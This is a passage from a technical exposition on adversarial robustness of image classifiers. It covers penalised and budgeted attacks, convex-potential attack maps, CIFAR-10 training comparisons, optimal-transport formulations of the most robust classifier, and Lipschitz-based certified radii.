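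Another theorem shows that for any λ > 0, if L is finite and the inputs come from a density that is positive everywhere, the average shortfall is at most η with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows. In a large enough batch, most of the best attacks have a clean input within a distance r = √(η/(L + 2λ)). The objective is flat at its maximum and has curvature of at most L + 2λ, so its value at that clean input is within η/2 of the maximum. The shortfall for each of the few remaining inputs is at most K²/(4λ).

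The proof requires only that the ascent steps never make an attack worse. It relies almost entirely on the clean inputs covering the space densely. In m dimensions, the required batch size grows at least as fast as η^(−m/2). A CIFAR-10 image has m = 3,072, so halving η multiplies the required batch size by about 10⁴⁶². The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but it gives no guarantee for a batch of 256 images.

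Sharing can even make an attack worse, because an input's first choice may move it away from a starting point that would have led ascent to a better one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that running ascent before the first choice would prevent this, since the result could then never be worse than plain ascent. But this version loses the large-batch guarantee, and in their experiments the original order consistently found better attacks. In both versions, each round compares every input with every point in the pool, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the batch size.

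They also construct a case in which training stalls with plain ascent but not with the better attack. The loss is θ(f(z) − b), where f is the two-hill function and θ, between 0 and 1, is the only trainable parameter. They set b to the average of f at the two endpoints that plain ascent finds. The training gradient at the starting point, θ = 1, is then exactly zero, so θ never changes. With shared attacks, the gradient is about 163, so θ falls. They chose b to produce the stall, so the example shows that stalling is possible but is not evidence that it is common.

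### Attack maps with a convex potential

Multi-start ascent produces attacks only for the inputs in the batch, so the second fix is to train a network that gives an attack for any input. An optimal attack map is the gradient of a convex function, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues build a network ψ that is convex in its input for any parameter values, and use T(x) = ∇ψ(x) as the attack.

Each layer after the first computes

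y_next = s(A·y + W·x + c),

where y is the previous layer's output and every entry of A is positive. If the entries of y are convex functions of x, then A·y is convex too, and adding the linear term W·x + c doesn't change that. The activation s is convex and never decreases, so applying it keeps the result convex. To keep A positive during training, the network stores the logarithms of its entries. The last layer also adds a convex quadratic in x. This term makes it easy to start training near ψ(x) = ‖x‖²/2, whose gradient leaves every input in place.

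Training alternates between ψ and the classifier. Several gradient steps on the parameters of ψ raise the average penalised value over a batch, and then one step on the classifier lowers its loss at the attacked inputs.

The Monge gap is zero by construction from initialization onward. Input-convex networks can approximate any convex potential with bounded slope on a bounded, closed region, so the family is large enough, but gradient steps are not guaranteed to find its best member. With smooth activations the map is continuous, so it can only approximate the jumps that occur in optimal attacks when λ is small.

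Swapping two endpoints leaves the total loss unchanged only if both inputs have the same label. In the running example at λ = 0.5, the best attack moves an input at 1 with label +1 left to 0.66, and an input at 0.9 with label −1 right to 1.75, so the two attacks cross. An attack map for labelled data therefore needs a separate potential for each label, or a single potential that takes the label as an additional input.

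### Random attacks

An almost optimal attack can still give the wrong gradient for the training step. *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems* (Liu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where such an attack produces a gradient far from any valid one. The running example with an adjustable threshold b is similar. At λ = 0.05, the long attack on the input 5.01 is only 0.01 worse than the short one, but the derivative of the loss with respect to b is over a hundred times larger at the long attack.

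Entropic smoothing addresses this by replacing the maximum with a soft maximum:

φ_τ(x) = τ log E[exp((ℓ(Z) − λ‖Z − x‖²)/τ)],

where Z follows a fixed reference distribution, such as the uniform distribution over all permitted inputs, and τ > 0 is a temperature. The attack is now random. Relative to the reference distribution, its probability density at z is proportional to exp((ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖²)/τ). As τ falls to zero, the density concentrates on the best attacks and φ_τ approaches φ.

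With a uniform reference distribution on a wide interval around zero and τ = 0.1, the attacker takes the short and the long move with equal probability at the input 5. At 5.1, the odds are about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the short move, and the average derivative with respect to b is about 0.28. This derivative therefore changes gradually, whereas it would jump under the exact attack. At τ = 0.01, the odds at 5.1 are above 10,000 to 1, and the change is almost as abrupt as under the exact attack.

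Liu and colleagues show that the training gradient of φ_τ changes at a rate of at most a constant plus a term proportional to 1/τ. The second term reflects how suddenly probability shifts between competing attacks. Their bound on slope applies to the input, where kinks are harmless, but the loss must be differentiable in the classifier's parameters, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU networks.

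They also treat λ as another variable to optimise, which keeps the budget fixed while the classifier changes. Their method needs on the order of δ⁻⁴ steps and δ⁻⁶ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find parameters near which some average of the gradients has length at most about δ. Making δ ten times smaller therefore takes about a million times as many samples.

Randomness also increases the distance that the attack moves the input. If the loss were flat and the reference distribution uniform, the attack would be Gaussian noise with variance τ/(2λ) in each coordinate and a typical length of √(mτ/(2λ)). At λ = 30 on a CIFAR-10 image, the noise stays shorter than 0.5 only if τ is below about 0.005.

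Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested two methods of this kind. Both add an entropy term to the transport cost but sample the attack differently. The original Sinkhorn method estimates the soft maximum by nested random sampling, which was too noisy for images, so the team used Langevin sampling instead. Each Langevin step moves a candidate along the gradient, adds Gaussian noise, and then accepts or rejects the move. They ran 20 steps with 8 candidates per image. The Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao method evolves 32 interacting candidates per image. Both methods used an entropy weight of 0.05. If that weight plays the role of τ, the noise alone would have a length of about 1.6 once the sampler had settled, though 20 steps may be too few for it to settle.

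### Results on CIFAR-10

All the classifiers in the comparison were ResNet-18s, trained on clean images for 200 epochs and then for another 50 against each attacker. The batch size was 256, and the penalised methods used λ = 30. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested the classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and returns to the permitted ball after each step, and with the stronger AutoAttack ensemble, both with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

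| Attacker during training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Monge gap | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Budgeted, ε = 0.5 | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 0.000806 | 659 |
| Plain ascent | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 0.000801 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.00 | 53.12 | 49.61 | 0.00137 | 6,241 |
| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao | 91.03 | 53.28 | 50.37 | 0.00563 | 6,396 |
| Unconstrained network | 89.46 | 50.34 | 44.27 | 0.00325 | 11,051 |
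| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 0.000471 | 3,612 |
| Convex-network map | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 0.0000001 | 4,037 |

Accuracy under AutoAttack was 8.85 points higher with the convex-network map than with plain ascent, and 5.61 points higher with multi-start ascent. Both also kept more clean accuracy. The two attack networks had the same depth and width, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 13.44 points lower without the convexity constraint. The random attackers improved on plain ascent by at most 1.5 points and took almost five times as long.

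For the convex-network map, accuracy was only 0.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 3.55 points lower for plain ascent. The small difference is reassuring because a large one can mean that a classifier resists PGD only because its gradients are uninformative. AutoAttack is a search and may miss successful attacks, so 57.71% is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

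The Monge gaps give only limited evidence of why some methods are more robust. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues observe that the two most robust methods have the smallest gaps, as their theory would suggest. The pattern doesn't hold among the others, since the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao method has the largest gap of all but comes third under AutoAttack. The gap is also only a lower bound on an attack's shortfall. If it is in the same units as the penalty, plain ascent's gap shows only that its shortfall in the average penalised loss is at least 30 × 0.0008 = 0.024. The benefit may therefore come mostly from finding better endpoints, as in the two-hill example, with less crossing as a by-product.

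Differences in training may also have affected the results. Multi-start ascent used 30 ascent steps per image and its own step sizes, while the other gradient-based attackers used 20 steps. The endpoint condition implies that a penalised attack at λ = 30 is as long as the test budget only where the loss has a slope of 30, so the penalised methods may have trained against shorter attacks than the budgeted method did. The table gives one figure per method, without a spread over repeated runs.

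There is also reason for caution about the runtimes. According to the main text, the convex-network method is faster than every other distributionally robust baseline, but plain ascent, one of those baselines, took a third of the time. The appendix gives the figures in seconds per epoch, whereas the main text seems to treat them as totals.

On images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, multi-start ascent was the most accurate at 83.23%, ahead of the convex-network map at 82.77% and ordinary training at 81.92%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, ordinary training did best, with 87.12% against 82.56% for the convex-network map, so robustness to a worst-case attacker didn't carry over to this natural change in the data.

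Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they are not trying to build a state-of-the-art training pipeline and that their attackers could be combined with other training techniques. Their best result is well below the 75.78% that the public RobustBench networks averaged against AutoAttack at the same Euclidean budget in tests by Bai and colleagues. The measurements date from September 2026 and come from the group that designed both repairs.

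## What does the most robust classifier look like against a penalised attacker?

The previous sections assumed a fixed classifier. Now suppose a designer can choose any function as the classifier, and wants to minimise what the penalised attacker can achieve. If the penalty is finite and continuous, at least one of the best classifiers changes gradually with its input, and it may have to give probabilities instead of definite labels. This smoothness is not guaranteed if the attacker has a hard budget instead of a penalty.

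### The game

The classifier assigns probabilities f₁(z), …, f_K(z) to the K classes at each input z and draws its label from them. If the true label is i, the loss is 1 − f_i(z), the probability of an error. This extends the 0–1 loss to classifiers that randomise. The attacker can move an input from x to z, with penalty c(x, z), but can't change its true label. The penalty can be quadratic, λ‖z − x‖², or a hard budget, which is zero for moves up to ε and infinite for longer ones.

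Against a given classifier, the attacker treats each input separately. For an input x with label i, what remains to the designer is

g_i(x) = min over z of {f_i(z) + c(x, z)}.

This is the guarantee at x, and it equals one minus the penalised worst-case loss φ(x) for that label. The designer wants to maximise the average guarantee over the data, which is one minus the robust risk.

In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim extend two-class results on this game, by Pydi and Jog and others, to any number of classes. They prove that the optimal robust risk is the same whether the designer commits to a classifier first or the attacker commits to an attack first, so we can find it by solving the attacker's problem.

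### With two classes, the attacker pairs up inputs

If the attacker moves first, the designer's best reply at each location is the label with more mass there. The attacker therefore wants equal amounts of both classes in the same place. When a unit of class 1 and a unit of class 2 share a location, one unit of error results whichever label the classifier gives. The cheapest way to bring x₁ and x₂ together costs

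c₁₂(x₁, x₂) = min over z of {c(x₁, z) + c(x₂, z)}.

The attacker chooses a plan π that pairs mass from the two classes, using no more of either than the data contain, and maximises the total of 1 − c₁₂ over all pairs. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) points out that this is an optimal partial transport problem. "Partial" means that some mass may stay unpaired, because one class has more mass than the other or because the remaining pairs would have c₁₂ greater than 1.

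With the squared penalty, the two inputs meet at their midpoint, and the total penalty is λ‖x₁ − x₂‖²/2, half the penalty for moving one input all the way to the other. Pairing is worthwhile for inputs less than √(2/λ) apart. Kim and Kwon show that the midpoint is optimal for any penalty that is a symmetric, strictly convex function of the displacement.

With a hard budget, the attacker can pair two inputs with different labels only if they are at most 2ε apart, and does so without penalty. The optimal risk is therefore the largest mass that the attacker can pair. On a finite dataset with equal weights, finding this mass is a matching problem from graph theory. If no two inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, the optimal risk is zero.

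The designer's side gives the same number as a maximum over guarantees. For any classifier and any z, g₁(x₁) is at most f₁(z) + c(x₁, z), and g₂(x₂) is at most f₂(z) + c(x₂, z). Adding these and choosing the cheapest z gives

g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) ≤ 1 + c₁₂(x₁, x₂).

Each guarantee is also at most 1. The dual of the transport problem is to maximise the average guarantee under these constraints. In transport theory, the functions g₁ and g₂ are called potentials.

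### A classifier built from its guarantees

Any non-negative potentials that satisfy the constraints belong to an actual classifier. Set

f_i(z) = max over x of {g_i(x) − c(x, z)},

and replace negative values with 0. This is the smallest probability that honours every guarantee, because g_i(x) ≤ f_i(z) + c(x, z) rearranges to f_i(z) ≥ g_i(x) − c(x, z).

The probabilities never add up to more than 1. If x₁ and x₂ attain the two maxima at z, then

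f₁(z) + f₂(z) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) − c(x₁, z) − c(x₂, z) ≤ 1 + c₁₂(x₁, x₂) − c(x₁, z) − c(x₂, z) ≤ 1.

If one of the probabilities is 0, the sum is at most 1 because each guarantee is at most 1. If the sum is below 1, the designer can divide the remainder among the classes, since raising a probability can't weaken a guarantee.

For a finite training set, the maximum only needs to cover the training inputs of class i. With the squared penalty, f_i is then the upper outline of a set of upside-down paraboloids. Each paraboloid is centred on one of these inputs, x, and its peak has height g_i(x), the guarantee at that input.

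The slope bound follows from this picture. No paraboloid is higher than 1, so each one reaches zero within a distance of 1/√λ from its peak. Its slope at distance r is 2λr, which is at most 2√λ within that distance. The slope of every f_i is therefore at most 2√λ. Sharing the remainder equally preserves this bound when there are two classes and less than doubles it when there are more.

Kim and Kwon prove a slope bound for the potentials under more general costs. The cost has to be a continuous, symmetric and strictly convex function of the displacement that grows faster than linearly, and it has to meet a technical condition on its shape at large distances. The same bound carries over to the classifier, because 1 − f_i comes from 1 − g_i by the formula that produces g_i from f_i:

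1 − f_i(z) = min over x of {1 − g_i(x) + c(x, z)}.

The paper's assumptions cover the cost (‖z − x‖/ε)^p for p > 1. The attacker never moves an input further than ε, because the cost would then exceed 1, the value of an error. The slope of the cost at distance ε is p/ε, which is also the bound on the classifier's slope. This bound grows without limit as p rises and the penalty approaches a hard budget.

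With the hard budget, the formula makes f_i(z) the largest guarantee among inputs of class i within ε of z, so f_i jumps at the edges of the ε-balls around those inputs. Some optimal classifiers may be smooth, but their slope can't be bounded in terms of ε alone. If two inputs with different labels are 2ε + s apart, a perfect robust score requires f₁ to equal 1 on the ball around one and 0 on the ball around the other. These balls are s apart, so the slope of f₁ must reach at least 1/s somewhere between them.

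We can apply the same construction to an existing classifier by computing its guarantees and rebuilding the classifier from them. The rebuilt classifier's loss is the smoothed majorant from the section on attack maps, and its worst-case loss at every input is the same as the original's. With two classes and a squared penalty, the designer can therefore consider only classifiers with slope bound 2√λ without increasing the worst-case loss.

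The linear penalty λ‖z − x‖ doesn't satisfy Kim and Kwon's assumptions, but the argument for it is even shorter. Each g_i is a minimum of functions with slope λ, so g_i and the rebuilt f_i both have slope bound λ. The attacker leaves every input in place against a classifier with that slope bound. With two classes, the most robust classifier is therefore the one with the lowest ordinary error among those with slope bound λ.

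### Two training inputs

Suppose λ = 0.5 and two inputs have equal weight, −0.5 with label 1 and 0.5 with label 2. They are 1 apart, so the penalty for pairing them is 0.25 and the optimal robust risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The attacker moves both to zero, where the classifier is wrong half the time, and incurs a penalty of 0.125 for each.

| Classifier | Error without an attack | Penalised worst-case loss |
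|---|---|---|
| Label 1 left of zero, label 2 right of zero | 0 | 0.875 |
| Label 1 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f₁(z) = 0.5 − 0.5z for z between −1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The first classifier is perfect on clean data, but the attacker can flip either input at a penalty of 0.125. The last classifier is optimal. At zero, the correct class loses probability exactly as fast as the attacker's penalty rises, so the attacker gains nothing by moving either input slightly more or slightly less.

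The optimal guarantees add up to 1.25 here, which forces errors on clean data. The probability of label 2 at −0.5 must be at least g₂(0.5) − 0.5, since the penalty for moving the second input there is only 0.5. Likewise, the probability of label 1 at 0.5 must be at least g₁(−0.5) − 0.5. These two error probabilities sum to at least 0.25, so every optimal classifier has an average clean error of at least 0.125. Some optimal classifiers attain this minimum by bending near the two inputs instead of following the straight line in the table.

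### With several classes, attacks meet at barycentres

With K classes, the attacker can bring together one input from each class in a group A. The classifier can get only one of them right, so a group of |A| inputs yields |A| − 1 errors, at the cost

c_A = min over z of Σ c(x_i, z), where i runs over the classes in A.

The best meeting point for a group is a barycentre of its inputs, which for the squared penalty is their ordinary average. García Trillos and colleagues prove that some optimal attack sends all mass to barycentres, each of at most K training inputs with different labels. An input in a group of one stays where it is. The classifier's formula stays the same, with one constraint on the guarantees for each group.

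Suppose three classes have one input each, with equal weight, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side s. With a hard budget, all three inputs can reach the centre if s is at most √3ε ≈ 1.73ε, and the risk is 2/3. If s is between 1.73ε and 2ε, any two inputs can meet but not all three. The attacker moves half of each input's mass to the midpoint of each adjacent side, and the risk is 1/2. If s is greater than 2ε, the risk is zero. With the squared penalty, the attacker merges all three inputs whenever s is below √(2/λ), and the risk is (2 − λs²)/3, which falls continuously from 2/3 to zero as s increases.

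The class weights matter as well as the positions of the inputs. If one class in the middle case outweighs the other two together, the attacker pairs its input with each of the others separately and has no reason to pair those two with each other. No classifier then does better than one that predicts the heaviest class everywhere.

The transport problem quickly becomes large. With ten classes of 5,000 inputs each, the bound of García Trillos and colleagues allows about 10³⁷ meeting points, although they expect far fewer when the data have a favourable geometry. Their experiments used four classes of digits from MNIST, four classes from CIFAR, and a standard transport solver, the Sinkhorn algorithm. Its entropy term makes the computed risk a lower bound on the optimal risk. On CIFAR, the risk varied with the budget in a similar way whether the budget limited Euclidean distance or the largest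 pixel change. On MNIST, it varied far more abruptly under the pixel limit.

These lower bounds have little bearing on ordinary attacks. In the CIFAR plots, the budget for the largest pixel change runs from about 40 to 140, apparently on the scale from 0 to 255, where the usual budget is 8. Networks make many errors at 8, but those errors don't show that the classes are inseparable at that budget.

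### When neither side wants to change its strategy

A classifier and an attack are in equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on which strategies the players may use.

In the two-input example, no equilibrium exists if the classifier must give definite labels. Suppose such a classifier gets both inputs right, with p and q their distances from the nearest point with the wrong label. These distances add up to at most 1, so the penalised loss is at least 1 − 0.25(p² + q²), and so never below 0.75. If the classifier gets one of the inputs wrong, its loss is at least 0.5. A designer who moves first therefore can't get the loss below 0.5, while an attacker who moves first can't raise it above 0.375. In an equilibrium the two values would be equal. If the classifier can give probabilities, both values are 0.375, and the last classifier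 in the table is in equilibrium with the attack that moves both inputs to zero.

Pinot and colleagues prove non-existence for two classes whose inputs are spread over the whole space, with definite labels and an attacker who has both a cap and a penalty. This attacker moves only correctly classified inputs near the boundary, so the strip on the positive side is left with only negative inputs. The designer then does better by relabelling the strip as negative, which shifts the boundary and changes the best attack.

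This argument fails without the penalty. Pinot and colleagues give a counterexample with two bell curves, one per class, on either side of a boundary at the midpoint. An attacker who faces no penalty within the cap can move every input by the full ε towards the other class, including inputs that are already wrong or too far away to flip. Both curves shift inwards by the same amount, so the midpoint remains the best boundary, and the boundary and the attack are in equilibrium. They call this equilibrium trivial because it depends on the attacker being indifferent to useless moves.

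García Trillos and colleagues allow probabilistic classifiers and let the attacker split the mass of an input. Kim and Kwon, citing earlier work, note that this larger game always has an optimal classifier and an optimal attack under mild conditions on the cost. A hard budget also meets these conditions. Because the order of play doesn't matter, the optimal classifier and attack form an equilibrium. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, because their designer has fewer strategies.

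Whether the designer needs randomness depends on how the attacker is limited and on the number of classes. With two classes and a hard budget, some optimal classifier gives definite labels, a result that Kim and Kwon credit to Bungert, García Trillos and Murray. With three classes, there may be no such classifier. In the triangle with s between 1.73ε and 2ε, any two of the balls around the inputs overlap, so a classifier with definite labels can be right throughout at most one ball, and its risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes in each overlap has a risk of 1/2. With a squared penalty, even the two-input example requires randomness.

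Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case. They built such mixtures for CIFAR-10 and measured 55% accuracy under an attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

### A hard budget shortens the boundary

A hard budget affects the shape of the decision boundary but doesn't limit the classifier's slope. For a two-class classifier with definite labels, the worst-case error consists of the inputs misclassified without an attack and the correctly classified inputs within ε of the other side. The second part is the mass of a strip along the boundary. If ε is small and the density of each class is continuous, this mass is about ε times the length of the boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions), weighted by the total density of the data. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray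 call the second part a nonlocal perimeter, because it measures a strip of finite width instead of the boundary curve.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and ε = 0.01. A boundary of length 1 adds about one percentage point to the worst-case error. Bends that double its length add another point, so they are worthwhile only if they reduce the ordinary error by more than that.

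Relabelling a small island of one class to match its surroundings never raises the worst-case error. If a ball of radius at most ε has label 1 and everything for some distance around it has label 2, the attacker can push every class 1 input in the ball out of it, so the label doesn't protect those inputs. It also lets the attacker cause errors by pushing nearby class 2 inputs into the ball.

For classifiers with definite labels, the squared penalty has a similar effect. A correctly classified input at distance r from the boundary adds 1 − λr² to the loss, as long as r is below 1/√λ. Summing this over the strip around the boundary gives 2/(3√λ) times the boundary's weighted length, the same amount that a hard budget of ε = 2/(3√λ) would add. This holds only if the boundary is nearly straight and the density nearly constant over distances of 1/√λ. These terms favour short, simple boundaries,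 but the label still jumps at the boundary.

### How stable the best classifier is

A designer has only a sample of the data, or measurements with small errors. With a hard budget, even a tiny error can change the optimal risk substantially. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally weighted classes, each with one input, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, and ε = 1.

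All three inputs can reach the origin, so the attacker merges them there and the optimal risk is 2/3. If the third input moves slightly to the left, to (−1 − 1/n, 0), it can no longer reach the origin. Its distance from each of the other two is 2 + 1/n, so it can't meet either of them. The attacker can then merge only the first two, and the optimal risk is 1/3 for every n. As n grows, the data approach the original three inputs, but the risk jumps from 1/3 to 2/3 in the limit.

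The classifiers don't converge either. At the origin, the robust classifier has to assign probability 1/3 to each class for the original data, but probability zero to the third class for every shifted version.

These jumps go in only one direction. If a sequence of datasets approaches a limiting dataset, the limit of their optimal risks can be lower than the limiting dataset's optimal risk, but not higher. Slightly inaccurate data can therefore make a problem look much safer than it is, but not much more dangerous.

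Such jumps cannot occur when the cost satisfies Kim and Kwon's assumptions, because the same slope bound then applies to all the potentials. If a sequence of data distributions converges, the optimal risks converge to the optimal risk for the limiting distribution. Any corresponding sequence of optimal classifiers and attacks has a subsequence that converges to an optimal pair for that distribution.

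Whether the whole sequence converges depends on whether the optimum is unique. In the two-input example with equal weights, any g₁ from 0.25 to 1 is optimal, with g₂ = 1.25 − g₁. If class 1 has more weight, some of its mass stays unpaired. Any guarantee below 1 for that mass would be suboptimal, so g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0.25. Kim and Kwon prove a general result for two classes whose inputs have densities and connected supports. If some mass stays unpaired, the robust classifier is unique wherever there are data. If all mass is paired, the potentials are unique only up to adding a constant to one and subtracting it from the other. The optimal attack is unique for any number of classes with densities.

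The slope bound also limits the loss from designing on a sample. If the designer finds the best classifier for n random inputs, its robust risk on the full distribution exceeds the optimum by at most

2 max(2, L_c) W₁,

where L_c is the slope bound of the potentials and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the full distribution, with a cost equal to distance plus 1 for a changed label. For the squared penalty, L_c can be 2√λ.

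This bound shrinks slowly in high dimensions. In m ≥ 3 dimensions, Kim and Kwon obtain an average rate of n^(−1/m). For CIFAR-10 images, with m = 3,072, halving the bound would take about 10⁹²⁵ times as many images. They also prove a version for bounded data that replaces m with a measure of the data's own dimension, which helps if the images lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

The estimated risk behaves more regularly. If the optimal potentials are unique, the risk computed from n random inputs is approximately normally distributed around its average, with variation proportional to 1/√n. That average may still differ from the true risk. Kim and Kwon remove this bias by first adding noise to the inputs, but the result then describes the risk on noisy data. All these results are about the best classifier among all functions under the 0–1 loss. Kim and Kwon leave neural networks and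 their training losses to future work.

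## When does a limit on slope give the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example?

If the margin m has slope bound K, every adversarial example for an input x lies at least m(x)/K away. The true distance equals this bound exactly when the margin falls at rate K along the entire straight path from x to the nearest point on the decision boundary. Linear classifiers meet this condition everywhere. For other classifiers, whether the condition holds depends on the scores as well as the labels, because two score functions with the same decision boundary can give very different bounds.

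### The basic certificate

Suppose a classifier labels x correctly, so that m(x) > 0, and let z be any input that it labels differently, so that m(z) ≤ 0. Then

m(x) ≤ m(x) − m(z) ≤ K‖z − x‖,

and dividing by K gives ‖z − x‖ ≥ m(x)/K. No shorter perturbation changes the label. The same argument works for an incorrect label if the margin compares the predicted class with its best rival. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

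Without a bound on slope, a large margin doesn't guarantee that the nearest adversarial example is far away. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two classifiers around the same CIFAR-10 image. The margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average fall of almost 150 per unit of distance. A network with slope bound 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

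The certificate also depends on which function's slope is bounded. In the running example, the margin is x, so K = 1 and the certificate at x = 2 is exactly the distance to the boundary, 2. The logistic loss also has K = 1, but it rises from 0.127 at x = 2 to 0.693 at the boundary, so its slope bound guarantees a distance of only 0.566.

The slope bound only has to hold near x. If K_r bounds the slope within distance r of x, the label cannot change within the smaller of r and m(x)/K_r. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes such local bounds for neural networks. In its test, the average certified radius was 6.14 times the radius from a simple global slope bound of about 236.

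### Several classes and the factor √2

With more than two classes, designers usually bound the slope of the whole vector of scores F, so that ‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖. The difference F_y − F_j is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the difference can change √2 times as fast as F. The certified radius is therefore

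m(x)/(√2K).

A simple classifier shows that the factor is necessary. Suppose the input has two coordinates, which are also the scores, so F(x) = x and K = 1. At (1, 0) the margin is 1, but the distance to the boundary, the diagonal x₁ = x₂, is 1/√2. Moving to the nearest adversarial example, (0.5, 0.5), lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises the second by the same amount.

Brau and colleagues give the general factor as 2^(1/q) when both inputs and scores use the p-norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor is therefore 2 when attacks are measured by the largest pixel change (p = ∞). It is also 2 for Euclidean distance if each score has its own slope bound K, since the top score can fall at rate K while another rises at rate K. A slope bound on the margin itself needs no extra factor. With two classes, the margin is given by the single score f = F₁ − F₂, so a bound on the slope of f is enough.

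### When the margin falls at the full rate

Let p be the boundary point nearest to x, at distance d. On the straight line from x to p, the margin falls from m(x) to zero at a rate of at most K, so the certificate m(x)/K is at most d. It equals d only if the margin falls at rate K the whole way, because a slower fall on one stretch can't be offset by a fall faster than K on another.

When the certificate is exact and m is differentiable at x, the gradient reveals the attack. The margin falls at rate K towards p, and the gradient is at most K long, so it must point directly away from p. Hence

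p = x − m(x)∇m(x)/K².

Any other nearest adversarial example would have to lie in the same direction and at the same distance, so p is the only one. For a linear score this is DeepFool's closed formula. (Under a linear charge of λ = K, an attacker who wants to lower the margin breaks even at every point on this path.)

Knowing the smallest possible K is not enough to make the certificate exact. The score tanh(x) gives the same labels as the running example, and its slope reaches K = 1 at the boundary. But the score never exceeds 1, so the certificate never exceeds 1 either, even for an input 100 away from the boundary. Applying the inverse of tanh to the score recovers x, which gives the exact distance. Rescaling a score in this way leaves every label unchanged but can greatly enlarge the certificate.

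### The signed distance to the boundary

The ideal score for two classes is the signed distance f, which equals the distance to the boundary on one side and minus that distance on the other. It has slope bound 1. If u and v are on the same side, moving from u to v changes the distance to the boundary by at most ‖u − v‖. If they are on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses the boundary at some point w, so

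|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ ‖u − w‖ + ‖w − v‖ = ‖u − v‖.

The certificate |f(x)| is then the true distance by definition.

*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) constructs this function for essentially any two-class classifier, so a slope limit on the score doesn't restrict which decision boundaries are possible. If the construction starts from the most accurate possible classifier, no other classifier with the same error rate has better certificates. However, f is hard to compute. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the exact distance as effectively intractable for networks with differentiable activations, so practical methods compute lower bounds instead.

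Away from the boundary, the gradient of f has length 1 wherever it exists, and the nearest adversarial example is

x − f(x)∇f(x).

This formula gives a single point, so f can't be differentiable at an input with two nearest adversarial examples. The converse follows from the earlier result on penalised attacks. Let the loss be 0 on the boundary and −∞ elsewhere, and set λ = 1. The attacker must then move to the boundary and incur a penalty equal to the squared distance, so φ(x) = −f(x)². The earlier proof still applies because a limit of nearest boundary points is again a nearest boundary point, so φ is differentiable at x exactly when x has one nearest boundary point. Away from the boundary, f is differentiable exactly where f² is. The nearest adversarial example is therefore unique exactly where the signed distance is differentiable, which is the case at almost every input.

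A score whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere can still differ from the signed distance to the boundary. Suppose f(x) equals x up to x = 1, falls at rate 1 to 0.5 at x = 1.5, and then rises at rate 1. Its slope is 1 or −1 except at the two corners, but at x = 1.5 the certificate is 0.5 and the boundary is 1.5 away. For the certificate to be exact, the gradient must also keep its direction along the path to the boundary. Brau and colleagues note that if f is smooth and its gradient has length 1 throughout an open region around the boundary, f equals the signed distance near the boundary.

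### Ties and the shape of the boundary

Suppose one class fills a disc of radius R around the origin and the other class surrounds it. The signed distance to the boundary is f(x) = R − ‖x‖. Away from the centre, its gradient is −x/‖x‖, so every input, inside or outside the disc, has exactly one nearest adversarial example, the boundary point Rx/‖x‖ on the same ray from the origin. At the centre, the graph of f comes to a point, like the tip of a cone. The certificate is still exact there, but every boundary point is equally near, so the attacker has infinitely many best directions.

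Near the centre of the disc, a small change in the input can nearly reverse the direction of the attack. If two inputs inside the disc are both at distance d from the boundary, their nearest adversarial examples are R/(R − d) times as far apart as the inputs. With R = 1 and d = 0.9, the factor is 10. The penalised attack stretched distances in a similar way as λ approached L/2. The slope of f is bounded by 1, but its curvature grows without limit towards the centre.

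For a general smooth boundary, let r be the smallest radius among the largest touching balls, described in the first section, that lie inside the class's region. Every input x in the region at a distance d < r from the boundary has a unique nearest boundary point. To see why, let p be a nearest boundary point to x, and take the touching ball of radius r at p that lies inside the region. Its centre is on the same perpendicular to the boundary as x but further from p, so the ball of radius d around x fits inside it and meets its surface only at p. The larger ball has no boundary points in its interior, so every other boundary point is further from x than p is.

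An ellipse with half-axes 2 and 1 bends most sharply at the two ends of its long axis, where the largest ball that touches the boundary from inside has radius 0.5. A point inside the ellipse has more than one nearest adversarial example only if it lies on the long axis between −1.5 and 1.5. The ends of this segment are 0.5 from the boundary, which equals the ball's radius. The centre's two nearest adversarial examples are (0, 1) and (0, −1).

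Ties can also occur when the boundary is flat. If a class fills a strip of width 2, every input on the midline has two nearest adversarial examples. The touching balls explain this case too, since no ball wider than the strip fits inside it. If a class occupies a bounded region, ties occur whatever the region's shape, because the signed distance has a maximum inside it. If the signed distance were differentiable at that maximum, its gradient would have to be zero, but it has length 1 wherever it exists.

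### Building networks with slope one

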